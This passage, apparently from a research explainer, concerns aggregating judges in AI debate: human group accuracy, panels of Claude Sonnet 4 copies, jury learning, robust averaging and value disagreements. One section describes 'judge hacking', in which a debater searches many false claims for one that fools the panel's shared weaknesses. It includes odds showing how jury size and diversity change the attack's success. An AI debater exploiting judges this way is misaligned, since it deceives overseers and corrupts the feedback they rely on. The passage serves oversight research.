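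Most of the groups' 19-point improvement seems to have come from the debates, since the same 216 people improved by 13 points individually. Voting exaggerates a tendency the group's members already have, so it can lower accuracy before the debate and raise it afterwards. In the three experiments that supplied the judges, 58.6% of all individuals were right after the debate. By Condorcet's formula, independent groups of three such judges would be right about 63% of the time, which is close to what the groups achieved. But the margin of error for 72 groups is about 11 points either way, so the experiment doesn't show that a group of three is more accurate than one person.

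The groups' verdicts still depended heavily on who was in them. Where most members had started with the true general belief, the majority was right 83.3% of the time after the debate. Where most had started with the false one, it was right 41.7% of the time, up from 19.4%. Replacing one member could change which belief was in the majority.

The verdicts of real juries also depend on who sits on them. In *Down to the Last Strike*, Kostyshak and Sukhatme (2025) studied criminal trials in a Florida county, where lawyers can reject a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. A defence lawyer who uses every rejection has probably drawn an unfavourable pool, and may have wanted to reject more people. Black defendants whose lawyers used every rejection were about 19 percentage points more likely to be convicted than those whose lawyers left one unused. If the two sets of cases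 are otherwise alike, as Kostyshak and Sukhatme assume, luck in which jurors were drawn changed a considerable number of verdicts.

Discussion did not measurably improve the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' human judges. In one experiment, 127 people discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes. The share who were right rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, and was 62.2% after the discussion. Their average confidence, however, rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person talked with two AI models that defended opposite answers, and the share who were right went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

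This result is disappointing, given that group discussion succeeded with logic puzzles. In those puzzles, one person could show the others a step that settled the question. Someone who has read three rounds of debate about a nuclear fusion experiment may have nothing comparable to add, and everyone else in the group has read the same three rounds.

### When to trust confidence

Confidence was a fairly good guide to people's accuracy after a debate. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% of all judges were right, compared with 74.0% of those who gave a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Weighting votes by confidence could therefore help, but it changed the result by only two groups out of 72.

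In the AI panels, Claude Sonnet 4 judges whose instructions contained a false general belief were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so weighting their votes by confidence would favour the mistakes. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists confidence weighting among its open questions and suggests, among other things, giving less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. However, someone who is well calibrated on chemistry may not be well calibrated on economics.

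### Panels of AI models

For most of the AI panels, Carro and colleagues used three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They gave some copies a true general belief and the rest a false one. Neither voting nor weighted voting improved significantly on the panels' accuracy before the debate, and seven judges did no better than three.

Three-judge panels scored lower when the judges had to agree. The majority was right in 49.0% of panels after the debate, but only 44.0% of panels agreed on the right answer. Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it never agreed, which happened in about 16 of the 386 panels. The number of correct panels fell by 19, so much of the drop could come from counting "no agreement" as a wrong answer.

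Judges in the minority often gave in, whether or not they were right. The table shows how often they changed their answer during discussion when they didn't have to reach agreement.

| Panel | Held the right answer | Held the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

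In the uniform panels, judges with the right answer gave up their answer more often than judges with the wrong one, although in a three-judge comparison they had been slightly more confident. In the diverse panels, judges with the wrong answer gave up theirs more often. This difference between uniform and diverse panels is statistically clear for seven judges but could be due to chance for three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in the diverse seven-judge panels, while accuracy fell slightly in the uniform ones.

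Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers may have been more persuasive in the uniform panels, which would weaken the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They also suggest that judges given a false belief may have held on to it more firmly. In that case, the result would be much less relevant to judges who formed their beliefs in the ordinary way.

It is also unclear why the diverse panels did better. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be the mix of five different models or the invented identity given to each judge, which included a religion and a political affiliation. The diverse panels were already more accurate before the debate (61.3% compared with 50.5% for seven judges), partly because their members complied less with the instruction to hold a false belief. The researchers tested only two panel sizes and never tried voting in diverse panels.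 They call all their panel results preliminary.

### A jury against a debater who looks for weaknesses

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call for ways to stop debaters from exploiting a judge's systematic errors. They argue that a diverse jury might reduce the danger because an argument that fools one member may not fool the others. Carro and colleagues report that the three also predict that a jury of any size will preserve a bias its members share.

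The number of judges matters more when a debater can choose among many false claims. Suppose each judge would accept 10% of such claims, and Bob can search through 100 of them for one that would win the debate. Against a single judge, he almost certainly finds one. If three judges have unrelated weaknesses, a given claim fools a majority only 2.8% of the time, but Bob still has a 94% chance of finding one that does. With eleven such judges, his chance falls to about 3%. If the same claims fool all eleven, he is as likely to succeed as against one.

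So a panel that helps only modestly on ordinary questions could help a lot against this kind of attack, provided its members' weaknesses are unrelated. Carro and colleagues' experiments don't test this, since their debaters defended assigned statements and couldn't search for ones that would fool the panel. Testing it would require training debaters against the panel itself and then checking whether they had found weaknesses its members share.

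### Recording whose view an answer reflects

A single figure for the majority hides who was in it. Mitchell Gordon, Michelle Lam and colleagues proposed a remedy called jury learning in *Jury Learning* (2022), which was about training AI systems to classify content such as abusive comments. The usual procedure trains a system on the label that most raters chose. Jury learning instead works in three steps:

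1. Train a model to predict how each individual rater would label a comment.
2. Have the system's user choose the make-up of a jury, such as how many of its members should be women or Black.
3. Draw jurors who fit that description and combine their predicted labels.

The user can then see which jurors disagree and how a different jury would have decided. In a test with people who do this kind of work, the juries they chose changed 14% of the classifications.

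The same approach would fit debate well, because a model that predicts human verdicts is expected to judge most of the training debates anyway. It could predict each person's verdict separately and show that, say, most parents side with Alice and most doctors with Bob. But the predictions may be wrong, particularly for arguments unlike any the real person has judged, and debaters could learn to exploit those errors. Jury learning also doesn't settle who should be on the jury, though it makes that choice visible, which is better than hiding it in a majority label.

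### What a split panel should report

Taking the majority answer to a factual question is simple, but it treats a vote of six to five like a vote of eleven to none. The majority's share of the votes also isn't the probability that it is right. If judges are independently right 60% of the time and both answers were equally likely beforehand, each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Opposing votes cancel, so the probability that the majority is right depends only on its margin.

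| Vote | Share for the majority | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 60% |
| 7 to 4 | 64% | 77% |
| 11 to 0 | 100% | 99% |

If the judges share a weakness, these probabilities are too high.

Judges can also state probabilities. Suppose three of them put the chance that the water is unsafe at 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05. The majority verdict is "unsafe", but the average probability is 0.38. A family should probably not give the water to a baby at either 0.55 or 0.38, which is a reason to report the probability as well as the verdict.

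The average is sensitive to the third judge, who may be careful or may be broken. *RoPoLL*, a method for combining AI judges' scores, is designed for broken judges. It shows that a single corrupted judge can distort an ordinary average of scores without limit. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which limits the damage, but the example shows that one judge can still reverse the verdict. *RoPoLL* uses a more robust kind of average that tolerates corruption in up to half of the panel. The simplest robust average is the middle value, here 0.55. But if only the third judge noticed that the test kit had expired, the middle value discards the most useful opinion on the panel. Reporting the split, with each side's reasons, would let somebody check the kit.

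Training needs a simpler rule, since each debater must receive a reward. One could give the whole reward to the debater most judges chose, or divide it in proportion to the votes. Under the first rule, a debater who is sure of two judges out of three can ignore the third. Under the second, persuading the third judge still increases the reward, so a debater has more reason to answer a minority's objections.

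### When the disagreement is about values

What a vote shows depends on whether the question is one of fact or preference. Suppose 1,000 residents vote 600 to 400. If they are independent judges of a factual question, each right 60% of the time, the majority is almost certainly correct. If the question is whether the town should spend its money on new pipes or a night clinic, the vote shows that about 60% of such residents prefer the winning option. Asking another 10,000 would measure that percentage more precisely, but it wouldn't show that the other 40% are mistaken. AISI's agenda on human error assumes that an AI system's output has a quality that people could in theory know, and Condorcet's theorem requires the same assumption. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, point out that values vary greatly between people and cultures, and ask what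 human feedback measures.

When judges' values conflict, a panel should normally report the split and leave the choice to whoever is entitled to make it. A moral realist who was unsure of the answer could sensibly assign a probability of 0.6 to the claim that the pipes matter more, but a vote count is poor evidence for it.

Many verdicts mix the two kinds of disagreement, and a single vote from each judge can't be used to separate them. For example, three bail magistrates may differ both in their estimates of a defendant's risk and in how much risk they accept before requiring money bail.

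| Magistrate | Estimated risk | Limit | Own verdict | Verdict using the average estimate, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12% | 15% | Release | Demand money |
| Second | 20% | 30% | Release | Release |
| Third | 28% | 15% | Demand money | Demand money |

If the magistrates simply vote, the defendant goes free by two to one. If they first pool their estimates, which are evidence about a fact, and then each apply their own limit, the verdict reverses. Pooling is reasonable if the three estimates are about equally reliable. The remaining disagreement, between a limit of 15% and one of 30%, is about how much risk the public should bear to keep someone out of jail before trial. A legislature could set that limit for every magistrate, leaving the panel to decide only the estimate.
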